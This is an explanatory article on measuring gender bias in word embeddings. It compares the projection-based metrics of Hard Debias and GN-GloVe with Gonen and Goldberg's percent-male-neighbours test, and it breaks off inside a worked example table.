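# Percent male neighbours and the "lipstick on a pig" critique of debiasing word embeddings

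## Word vectors, nearest neighbours and the gender direction

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, which is a list of usually 50 to 1,000 numbers. A program learns these numbers from the words that occur around each word in a large body of text. Words with related meanings get similar vectors, so embeddings became common in web search, document classification and sentiment analysis in the 2010s. The vectors also reflect stereotypes. In a widely used embedding built from Google News articles, "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" are nearer to "she", while "captain", "architect" and "philosopher" are nearer to "he".

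Whether debiasing has removed stereotypes from word vectors depends on how one measures the stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) scored a word by how far its vector points along a line between "she" and "he". The paper's removal method, Hard Debias, brings that score to zero for words like "nurse", and a 2018 method called GN-GloVe trains new vectors with much the same aim. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined which words still lie close to one another after debiasing. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The paper proposed scoring a word by the share of male-leaning or female-leaning words among its nearest neighbours, a score later named percent male neighbours (PMN). By that score, much of the bias had survived.

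### How a program learns the vectors

The idea behind word vectors comes from linguists of the 1950s, who held that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach often is, will guess that it is a leafy green.

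Word2vec, the software behind the Google News embedding, turns this guess into a training task. In the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe, every word starts with a random vector, and the program moves through the text a few words at a time. When it meets "apricot jam", it treats "apricot" and "jam" as a real pair and draws a handful of random words from the vocabulary to make false pairs, "apricot" with "Tolstoy", say. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

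$$\log \sigma(c \cdot w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-n_i \cdot w)$$

where $w$ is the vector of the word, $c$ that of its real companion, $n_1$ to $n_k$ those of the random words, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The dot product $c \cdot w$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. So each step pulls "apricot" a little towards "jam" and pushes it a little away from "Tolstoy". After billions of words, "apricot" and "peach" have received similar pulls and end up close together, even if they seldom share a sentence.

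GloVe, developed at Stanford (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), first counts how often each word $j$ occurs near each word $i$, written $X_{ij}$. It then fits vectors so that the dot product of each pair, plus a constant for each word, is as close as possible to $\log X_{ij}$. A weighting keeps very rare and very common pairs from dominating the fit. The paper uses the logarithm because ratios of probabilities carry meaning. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is about a twelfth as likely, and for "water", which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" reflects what distinguishes the two words. For the same reason, one can hope that "man" minus "woman" will roughly equal "king" minus "queen".

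Nobody gives either program a list of stereotypes, and simply counting phrases would not reveal them reliably. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual, so a count of such phrases would make nursing look like a male profession. The vector for "nurse" still leans female because it depends on all the contexts where the word occurs and on the other words that share those contexts.

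Both methods give a word one vector for all its senses, so "man" has the same vector in "man the station" as in "man and woman". Later language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. The older methods are still used, though. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text because the 2014 vectors were out of date.

### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

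To compare two words, one usually takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The result is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin work through a case with raw counts in place of learned vectors, so that each entry has a plain meaning: how often the word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia.

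| Word | pie | data | computer | Cosine with "information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 | 0.018 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 0.996 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 1 |

For "digital" and "information", the dot product is 12,254,481 and the lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, which gives a cosine of 0.996. "Information" has far larger counts, but dividing by the lengths cancels that out, so only the direction matters. Researchers often divide each vector by its length at the start, so that every vector has length 1 and the dot product equals the cosine.

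To find a word's nearest neighbours, one computes the cosine between its vector and that of every other word in the vocabulary, sorts the words by cosine and keeps the top $k$. The Stanford NLP Group lists the nearest neighbours of "frog" in GloVe as "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus", most of which are scientific names for kinds of frog. Neighbours are words with similar vectors, so "nurse" and "receptionist" can be neighbours even if they never occur side by side in a text.

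### The gender direction

Since differences between vectors carry meaning, subtracting "she" from "he" should leave something like gender. That difference is the simplest gender direction, and a word's bias by projection is its component along it:

$$\text{bias}(w) = w \cdot (\text{he} - \text{she})$$

For vectors of length 1, this is the cosine with "he" minus the cosine with "she". If a word had a cosine of 0.20 with "he" and 0.35 with "she" (invented figures), its bias would be −0.15, a female lean. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the female side is positive in their charts.

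A single pair of words gives an unreliable gender direction because the words can have other uses. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" is a verb in law, while "grandmother" is not. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, among them "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the difference between the vectors in each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This top component accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than the top component does for ten random vectors, and they took it as the gender direction $g$.

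The researchers also checked the pairs against people's judgement. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied words they considered male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and others they considered male or female by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers kept the 50 most frequent male and 50 most frequent female suggestions from each list, and tested whether each word lay closer to "she" or to "he". This rule sorted 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words correctly. These results support the gender direction, but "waitress" and "sewing" fall on the same side of it, so the projection alone can't be used to separate definitions from stereotypes.

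### Neutral words and direct bias

Someone has to classify words as inherently gendered or neutral using information from outside the embedding. Inherently gendered words have gender in their definition, such as "mother" or "king". All other words are neutral, including "nurse" and "engineer", whatever stereotypes attach to them. If the vector for "nurse" leans towards "she", that counts as bias, whereas the same lean is correct for "mother".

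To separate gendered words from neutral ones, Bolukbasi and colleagues began with 26,377 frequent lower-case words and phrases from the Google News embedding. They picked out those whose definition in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, contains a word like "female", "man" or "daughter". The search also caught words like "mating", so they checked the results by hand and treated doubtful cases as neutral, including "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment. This left 218 gendered words. A classifier trained on them then found more in the full vocabulary of three million entries, bringing the total to 6,449.

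They call the choice partly subjective, and some entries on the list are debatable, such as "feminism", "obstetrics", "barbershop" and "deer". The list also includes "moms" but not "mums". Gonen and Goldberg reused the word lists of the methods they were testing, so when they ranked the remaining vocabulary, "mums" appeared among the most female-leaning "neutral" words. A few misclassified words among tens of thousands will hardly change an average, but they matter more when a test selects only the most extreme words.

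With a set $N$ of neutral words in hand, one can put a figure on a whole embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues define its direct bias as

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

The absolute value stops male and female leanings from cancelling. The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. At $c = 1$ the formula is a plain average, while at $c = 0$ even a slight overlap with the gender direction counts in full. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the result with $c = 1$ was 0.08.

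Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component, but the component is smaller than "substantial" suggests. In 300 dimensions, a random direction would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any given word, so the average for occupation words is a little less than twice what chance would produce. This comparison is rough because real word vectors are not spread out evenly. For a word with a cosine of 0.08, the gender direction accounts for 0.64% of the squared length of its vector. The average also doesn't show the words at the extremes, which are the ones people worry about.

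### How well the projection tracks stereotypes

A small component can still put words in a meaningful order. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten US-based workers judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and compared the resulting scores with the projections. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.51. The researchers call that strong. Moderate seems fairer, though ten votes per word give only a coarse measure, and noise in the votes would lower the correlation. The rankings from two different embeddings agreed more closely. When the researchers projected the same occupations in a GloVe embedding built from web pages, the correlation with the first embedding's ranking was 0.81, so the pattern does not come from one newspaper archive or one training method.

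Their second test used analogies. A program searched the Google News embedding for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to "she" minus "he", and ten workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers found 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and at least half saw a gender stereotype in 29, such as "sewing" and "carpentry" or "nurse" and "surgeon". Analogies are a loose measure, though they make vivid examples. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the usual arithmetic for solving them tends to return one of the input words, or a variant of it, unless the program excludes those words.

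The gender associations of word vectors can be checked against employment figures, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, scored 50 occupations by their similarity to eight female words and eight male ones, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the United States. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, found a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations, using British figures, different GloVe vectors and longer word lists. Their ranking places "secretary" among the most male occupations, probably because the vectors came from Wikipedia and newswire, where a secretary is quite likely to be a secretary of state.

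A word's position along the gender direction carries information about stereotypes and about the world. Gonen and Goldberg accept this and call the direction "a great indicator of bias", but they object to treating it as the whole of the bias.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues also introduced a test that compares sets of words and needs no gender direction, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. WEAT takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, for example eight male and eight female first names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, for example eight words about careers and eight about family. The association of one word is

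$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

and the test statistic is the total of these associations over the words in $X$ minus the total over the words in $Y$.

A large positive value means that the male names lie closer to the career words, relative to the family words, than the female names do. A permutation test checks whether the value could be due to chance. It pools the sixteen names, splits them into two groups of eight in all 12,870 possible ways, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger value than the original grouping. The effect size, which cannot exceed 2, is the difference between the two groups' average associations divided by the standard deviation of the associations over all the names.

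Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81, with a p-value below 0.001, when they tested male and female names against career and family words. The effect size was 1.06 for mathematics against arts and 1.24 for science against arts, using male and female words such as "brother" and "sister" instead of names. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the career result is not comparable with the 0.72 that psychologists had measured in people, because the "subjects" in their test are words.

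The outcome also depends on the choice of words. When Sutton and colleagues replaced the short lists of names with much longer ones from a baby-name site, the gap between male and female names in their association with work and family became minor. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises treating WEAT results with caution, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

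## How two methods remove the gender direction, and why neighbours stay

Hard Debias edits the vectors of an existing embedding, while GN-GloVe trains new ones. Both aim to leave neutral words with little or no component along the gender direction, and Hard Debias removes that component completely. Neither method changes the similarity between two neutral words much. If two words have a cosine of 0.60 and gender components of ordinary size, Hard Debias lowers the cosine to 0.597. So "nurse" can stop being closer to "she" than to "he" and still have "receptionist" as a neighbour.

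### Finding the gender direction

Hard Debias starts from the ten gendered pairs, such as "she" and "he". For each pair $D_i$, the program computes the midpoint $\mu_i$ of the two vectors and records how far each word lies from it. Bolukbasi and colleagues collect these offsets in a matrix, with the vectors written as rows:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{w \in D_i} \frac{(w-\mu_i)^T (w-\mu_i)}{|D_i|}$$

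The gender direction $g$ is the top principal component of $C$, scaled to length 1. The method also works with several components, which together form a "gender subspace", but Bolukbasi and colleagues chose one.

The 2016 paper describes a principal component analysis of the ten difference vectors, but the published code instead uses each word's offset from the midpoint of its pair. A comment in the source code of Responsibly, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, lists this mismatch as a mistake in the article. The choice matters because a standard principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If all ten differences point from male to female, their average is roughly the gender direction itself, so subtracting it would remove the direction the analysis is meant to find. The two offsets in a pair are equal and opposite, so they average to zero and the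 subtraction leaves them unchanged.

The result also depends on how the words are paired. In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues repeated an earlier study of this question with word2vec vectors they trained on *New York Times* articles. With correct gender pairs, the top component had male words at one end and female words at the other. When the same words were shuffled into the wrong pairs, gender words still ranked highest, but "she" and "his" were at the same end. Across their collection of word lists, correct pairs nearly always gave one dominant component, while shuffled pairs gave a more gradual decline from one component to the next. But in some cases the shuffled pairs had the stronger top component, so a dominant component doesn't prove that the pairs capture what they should.

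Using one direction for gender in English seems defensible. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) compares gender pairs with random pairs and reports that roughly one gender direction is important and that any further directions are no different from chance.

### Neutralize and equalize

Any word vector splits into a part along the gender direction and a part at right angles to it:

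$$w = w_g + w_\perp, \qquad w_g = (w \cdot g)\,g$$

The neutralize step discards $w_g$ for every neutral word and stretches the rest back to length 1:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

Scaling a word's vector back to its original length after removing the gender component stretches it only slightly. A word with a gender component of 0.08, the average size for occupations in the Google News embedding, keeps 99.7% of its length when that component is removed.

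Neutralizing alone doesn't put "babysit" at equal distances from "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words differ in other ways besides the gender direction. The equalize step therefore edits a list of gendered pairs as well. Let $\nu$ be the midpoint of a pair after removal of its gender component. With a single gender direction, the two words become

$$e_1 = \nu + \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g, \qquad e_2 = \nu - \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

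They now agree in everything except gender, where they are mirror images, and the square root gives both of them length 1.

Equal distance follows in two lines. The difference $e_1 - e_2$ is a multiple of $g$, and a neutral word $w$ has no component along $g$, so

$$w \cdot e_1 - w \cdot e_2 = w \cdot (e_1 - e_2) = 0$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance $\|w-e\|^2$ equals $2 - 2\,w \cdot e$, so equal dot products mean equal distances. With "he" and "she" on the list of pairs, "nurse" is now equally far from both. "Babysit" is equally far from "grandmother" and "grandfather", but can still be closer to them than to "gal" and "guy".

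In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side, with "female" further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that phrases like "male nurse" are responsible. If the method only rescaled each word's own gender component, both words would end up with the same vector. Placing them symmetrically about zero avoids this.

Equalizing also removes useful distinctions from the embedding, such as the fact that "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a legal verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offer a softer version, which transforms the embedding to shrink the gender components of neutral words while changing the dot products between all words as little as possible. It removed less bias in their tests.

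Three years after Hard Debias was introduced as a geometric procedure, *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gave it some theoretical support. Word2vec and GloVe both behave as if they were splitting a large table of co-occurrence statistics into word vectors and context vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased with respect to "male" and "female" if its table entries for the two are equal. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and each context vector is a fixed multiple of the corresponding word vector, then the two entries for a word $w$ are equal exactly when $w \cdot (\text{male} - \text{female}) = 0$. Under these assumptions, removing the $\text{male} - \text{female}$ direction gives the same result as training on a corpus without the bias.

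The proof requires leaving the vectors at their original lengths and removing everything the difference vectors span, not just their top component. Hard Debias does neither. The guarantee also covers only the pairs that define the direction, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policewoman" over "policeman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing.

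### The original tests of Hard Debias

After debiasing, the projection test gives zero apart from rounding error, as the algebra requires. The Responsibly documentation lists a direct bias of 0.073 for the Google News vectors before debiasing and about 0.000000002 afterwards.

Bolukbasi and colleagues put more weight on analogies. When they repeated the analogy test on the debiased vectors, the share of the 150 pairs in which most workers saw a stereotype fell from 19% to 6%. The number of analogies that workers found appropriate stayed about the same. "He is to doctor as she is to ..." gave "nurse" before debiasing and "physician" after.

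Most of this result follows from how Hard Debias is constructed, so it adds little independent evidence. After the equalize step, "she" minus "he" lies exactly along $g$. The difference between two neutralized words has no component along $g$, so its score as an analogy is zero. "Nurse" and "surgeon" therefore can't appear as a pair on the new list, however many stereotyped neighbours each word still has. Most workers judged nine pairs on the published list to be stereotyped, including "hostess" and "bartender", "ballerina" and "dancer", and "maid" and "housekeeper". Each of the nine contains a word that Hard Debias treats as inherently gendered and so does not neutralize.

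The "doctor" puzzle works in a similar way. The usual arithmetic searches for the word closest to "doctor" plus "she" minus "he". After debiasing, adding "she" minus "he" doesn't change how neutral candidates rank, so the best of them is the nearest neutral neighbour of "doctor". The starting figure of 19% may also be too high. The generator never pairs a word with itself, so it can't produce "he is to doctor as she is to doctor", and the documentation of Responsibly warns that this rule can artificially create biased analogies.

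The last set of tests checked whether the vectors were still useful. Two benchmarks compare the cosines between words with people's ratings of how alike the words are, and a third tests ordinary analogies. The similarity scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, while the analogy score stayed at 57.0. Bolukbasi and colleagues reasonably concluded that debiasing does no harm. But scores on the similarity benchmarks don't change if the similarities between words don't change, and those similarities also determine a word's neighbours.

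### GN-GloVe and its last coordinate

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) criticise Hard Debias for relying on a classifier to pick out the neutral words, because any mistake by the classifier carries over into the vectors. They also object that it deletes gender information that people working in medicine or social science may need.

Their answer is to store gender in one place during training. In GN-GloVe, each vector consists of a main part $w^{(a)}$ and a single last coordinate $w^{(g)}$, which users can drop later. The program minimizes

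$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

The first term, $J_G$, is the ordinary GloVe loss. The second term works on seed words that are male or female by definition. If $S_M$ is the sum of the last coordinates of the male seed words, and $S_F$ the same sum for the female ones, then

$$J_D = -|S_M - S_F|$$

Because of the minus sign, $J_D$ falls as male and female words move apart in the last coordinate. Limiting the coordinates to between −1 and 1 stops the words from moving apart forever. An alternative version of this term pulls male words towards 1 and female words towards −1.

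The third term concerns the neutral words $\Omega_N$, which Zhao and colleagues identify from WordNet definitions:

$$J_E = \sum_{w \in \Omega_N} \left( v_g \cdot w^{(a)} \right)^2$$

Here $v_g$ is the gender direction within the main part, the average difference between male words and their female partners. The program re-estimates it at the start of each pass through the data. $J_E$ is smallest when the main part of every neutral word is at right angles to $v_g$, which is also the goal of the neutralize step. But $J_E$ is a penalty balanced against the other terms (both weights were 0.8), so some gender component usually remains.

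Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on the same 2017 copy of English Wikipedia and measured the average projection of occupation words on "he" minus "she". It was 0.080 for GloVe and 0.052 for GN-GloVe, a reduction of 35%. Applying Hard Debias to the GloVe vectors reduced it to 0.019. It is unclear why some projection remains, but it may be because the occupation list, which comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, contains titles like "businesswoman" that Hard Debias leaves gendered.

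GN-GloVe was better than GloVe at telling definitions from stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues wrote 440 questions, each with four word pairs, and checked which pair best matched "he" and "she". With GN-GloVe, the best match was a definitional pair such as "waiter" and "waitress" in 97.7% of the questions and a stereotyped pair such as "doctor" and "nurse" in 1.4%, compared with 80.2% and 10.9% for GloVe. However, 20 of the 22 definitional pairs had served as seed words, so the training had already pushed these words apart. On the 40 questions that used the other two pairs, the figures were 75% and 15% for GN-GloVe and 57.5% and 20% for GloVe. This improvement is less striking and rests on only two word pairs.

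As with Hard Debias, scores on the general benchmarks changed little. They rose by one to three points on five of the six similarity benchmarks and fell by about two on the two analogy benchmarks.

### Why the neighbours stay

The effect of neutralizing on similarity takes only a few steps to work out. Take two neutral words with vectors $w$ and $v$ of length 1, and let $a = w \cdot g$ and $b = v \cdot g$ be their gender components. Splitting both vectors gives

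$$w \cdot v = ab + w_\perp \cdot v_\perp$$

because the part along $g$ and the part at right angles to it don't mix. By Pythagoras, the remaining parts have lengths $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-b^2}$. After the program stretches them back to length 1, the new similarity is

$$\text{sim}' = \frac{w \cdot v - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

The gender direction contributes only the product $ab$ to the original similarity, which is very small when $a$ and $b$ are both small. For two words with a cosine of 0.60, the formula gives the following results.

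| Gender component of first word | Gender component of second word | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.629 |
| 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.600 | 0.758 |

In the first row, neutralizing subtracts $0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0064$ from 0.60 and divides the result by 0.9936. When both words have the same gender component $t$ and an original cosine $s$, the drop in cosine is $t^2(1-s)/(1-t^2)$. The drop grows roughly with the square of the gender component, so it is about fifteen times larger at 0.30 than at 0.08. It shrinks as $s$ approaches 1, so the closest neighbours on the same side lose the least.

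Removing the gender direction hardly changes the neighbour list of a weakly gendered word. If the words' components along that direction are 0.08, one neighbour can overtake another only if their cosines with the target word differed by no more than about 0.01 beforehand. Gonen and Goldberg likewise write that most word pairs keep their previous similarity "almost by definition".

A strongly female word, by contrast, loses some similarity to other strongly female words, gains a little with words that have no gender component, and gains a lot with strongly male words, so some neighbours will change places. But the large gain in the last row requires an unusual pair. The two words must have had a cosine of 0.60 even though their opposite genders lowered it, so they must be very alike in every other respect. For two strongly gendered words on the same side, neutralizing lowers the cosine from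 0.60 to 0.51 before the rescaling. We can't tell from the formula how many stereotyped neighbours survive in this group, because that depends on which other words are close by. Gonen and Goldberg tested it and found that a clustering program could still sort the 1,000 most stereotyped words by gender with 92.5% accuracy after Hard Debias.

Much of the similarity that remains is legitimate. "Nurse" and "midwife" should be close because both jobs involve medical care. Other similarities are harder to justify. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a method that also moves the neighbours, lists "homemaker" as the second-nearest neighbour of "schoolteacher" in GloVe, "housewife" as the fourth and "waitress" as the eighth. These words presumably share contexts because writers use them in similar passages about women. Those contexts affect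 all the coordinates of the vectors, so deleting one direction out of 300 removes only the small part of their effect that lies along the difference between "he" and "she".

The formula doesn't apply directly to GN-GloVe, which trains its vectors from scratch, but its training loss doesn't stop neutral words from ending up close together either. $J_E$ penalizes one direction in the main part, and no term penalizes similarity between two neutral words. If "nurse" and "receptionist" occur near the same words, $J_G$ still pulls their vectors towards each other.

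### Indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the similarity between two neutral words. They called this indirect bias and listed its reduction among the goals of debiasing. To measure it, they compared the similarity of two words before and after removing the gender direction:

$$\beta(w,v) = \frac{1}{w \cdot v}\left( w \cdot v - \frac{w_\perp \cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|} \right)$$

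The fraction inside the brackets is $\text{sim}'$ from the derivation above, so $\beta$ is the share of the original similarity that disappears. It is 0 if neither word has a gender component, and 1 if the words have nothing in common apart from gender. In the table, $\beta$ is 0.4% for the pair with components of 0.08, 6.6% for the pair with components of 0.30, and −26% for the pair on opposite sides, because removing the gender direction raises their similarity.

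Their example uses "softball" and "football", both neutral by definition. They projected the occupation words onto the difference between the two. The words at the "softball" extreme were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". "Pitcher" belongs there because softball has pitchers, and its $\beta$ with "softball" was −1%. The $\beta$ was 67% for "receptionist", 35% for "waitress" and 29% for "registered nurse". At the "football" extreme, "footballer" had a $\beta$ of 2% with "football", while "businessman" had 31%. So "receptionist" seems to be close to "softball" mainly because both words lean female.

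The 67% is a large share of a small cosine similarity. If neither word has a gender component above 0.3, $\beta$ can be that high only when the original cosine was about 0.13 or less, and words that far apart are very unlikely to be neighbours. For true neighbours, with cosines of 0.6 or more, $\beta$ stays small even when both words are strongly gendered. The softball example shows that gender can produce a weak association between words that are otherwise almost unrelated, but we can infer little from it about the neighbours of "nurse".

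After Hard Debias, the words closest to "softball" were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". "Receptionist" and "waitress" had moved down the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this "promising qualitative improvements" and explain that they could not go further because nobody knows the true extent of indirect bias. They claim more in their discussion, where they write that Hard Debias significantly reduces both direct and indirect bias, although this example is their only evidence about indirect bias.

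$\beta$ cannot measure the stereotyped associations that remain in other dimensions, because once two neutral words have lost their gender components, $\beta$ between them is zero by definition. Measuring those associations requires some record of which words were stereotyped before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour count uses the original embedding as that record.

Gonen and Goldberg write in a footnote that earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues treats indirect bias mostly as a nuance, does not measure how widespread it is before and after debiasing, and offers no method to deal with it. The complaint about measurement is justified. The complaint about the lack of a method is a little harsh, since Hard Debias removes the part of indirect bias that runs along the gender direction, although that part is small for close neighbours.

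### Removing more than one direction

If removing one direction isn't enough, an obvious next step is to remove several. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried this in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, using GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another method for training word vectors. They first analysed the differences between gender pairs. The top component held about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. The program Responsibly stops with an error if the top component explains less than half of the variance, so 48% would be slightly too low. These percentages describe the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", and don't measure how much of the stereotype in a word like "nurse" lies in each component.

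Kresin and colleagues then deleted one component, two components and so on, and measured the effects each time. Direct bias necessarily fell to nearly zero with the first deletion and stayed there in all three embeddings, because it measures only the direction which that deletion removes. Scores on WEAT, the test that compares sets of words such as names and careers, changed slowly, sometimes rose again as more components were deleted, and followed a different pattern in each embedding. No component had a strong effect on WEAT when deleted on its own. The researchers conclude that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions.

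Kresin and colleagues' conclusion is consistent with how similarity is calculated, but WEAT is an unreliable way to prove it. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that when each set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying difference. "Door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the two are compared with "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are compared with "man" and "woman". Longer word lists reduce the problem, but the test itself may still cause part of the erratic movement that Kresin and colleagues saw.

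Hard Debias assumes that gender bias lies in a linear subspace of the embedding. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) criticizes the method for not justifying this assumption, and tests a non-linear version. The assumption held up, so making the same removal non-linear isn't an easy fix for the bias that remains.

Removing more components also distorts the embedding. The average distance between a word's old and new vectors necessarily grew with each component that Kresin and colleagues deleted, because each deletion removes more of the vector. The share of nearest neighbours that a word kept is more informative, and it declined overall. They found no number of components that was best for every embedding and every measure. Deleting enough components does eventually change the neighbours, and Kresin and colleagues treat that change as damage to meaning.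 But their measure counts every lost neighbour equally, so it doesn't distinguish between "schoolteacher" losing "housewife" and losing "headmaster".

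## How percent male neighbours is computed

Percent male neighbours (PMN) is the percentage of a word's neighbours that are labelled male. Unlike a simple count of lost neighbours, it takes each neighbour's gender label into account. To test a debiased embedding, Gonen and Goldberg find the word's neighbours in that embedding and label them using the original one.

### The steps

1. Choose a vocabulary. Gonen and Goldberg take the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases and drop any with capital letters, digits or punctuation, or with more than 20 characters.
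2. Remove the inherently gendered words, using the word lists that come with the debiasing method.
3. Label each remaining word $v$ by its projection in the original embedding, $b_0(v) = v \cdot (\text{he} - \text{she})$. A positive value makes it a male word and a negative value a female word.
4. In the embedding under test, rank the other words by their cosine with the target word and keep the top $k$.
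5. Count the male words among them.

In symbols, with $N_k(w)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbours of $w$ in the embedding under test,

$$\text{PMN}_k(w) = \frac{100}{k} \sum_{v \in N_k(w)} \mathbf{1}[\,b_0(v) > 0\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The first two steps left 26,189 words for the Google News embedding and 47,698 for GloVe. The GloVe vocabulary is all lower case, so the rule about capitals removes nothing from it, which probably explains most of the difference.

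Removing the gendered words changes which words count as neighbours. Kumar and colleagues list "mother" as the 12th-nearest neighbour of "nurse" in GloVe and "woman" as the 24th. Both words are female by definition, so the 2019 calculation skips them and uses the next neutral words instead. The score for "nurse" then depends only on words like "receptionist", which are linked to a gender only by stereotype.

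The labels have no middle category, so a word that barely leans male counts as much as "burly", one of the most male words in the Google News vocabulary.

Gonen and Goldberg do not give a value for $k$, but it was almost certainly 100. Evaluation code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, reruns the 2019 tests with 100 neighbours. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also uses 100 neighbours to test Wikipedia GloVe vectors. Its correlations between neighbour counts and original bias, 0.7727 for frequent words and 0.8200 for professions, match Gonen and Goldberg's GloVe figures to three decimal places. A different $k$ would be unlikely to reproduce both. Using 100 neighbours has since become customary, and *Shielded Representations* (2023), which proposes another debiasing method, does the same for each profession.

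### Why the labels come from the original embedding

After Hard Debias, "receptionist" has no male or female lean along the gender direction, so the debiased embedding can't be used to label such words as male or female. But people still stereotype receptionists, and the metric tests whether the vectors still group words with similar stereotypes together.

Human judgements would be the most direct source of labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected them for a few hundred occupations, but the neighbour count requires a label for every word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Gonen and Goldberg therefore use the original projection to approximate the social stereotype. GN-GloVe has no version from before debiasing, so its labels come from ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

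Fixed labels also make the scores before and after debiasing comparable. "Receptionist" is a female word in both counts, so if the score for "nurse" changes, its neighbours must have changed.

### An example with ten neighbours

This example uses invented figures. Suppose "nurse" has a gender component of −0.25 in the original embedding, where negative means female, and let $k$ be 10. The table lists the eleven words closest to "nurse". The last column applies the formula for neutralizing two words, $\text{sim}'$, to the original cosines.

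| Word | Original gender component | Label | Cosine with "nurse" before | Cosine after Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caregiver | −0.16 | female | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| physician | 0.04 | male | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| therapist | −0.07 | female | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| paramedic | 0.06 | male | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| pharmacist | −0.03 | female | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| receptionist | −0.26 | female | 0.54 | 0.51 |
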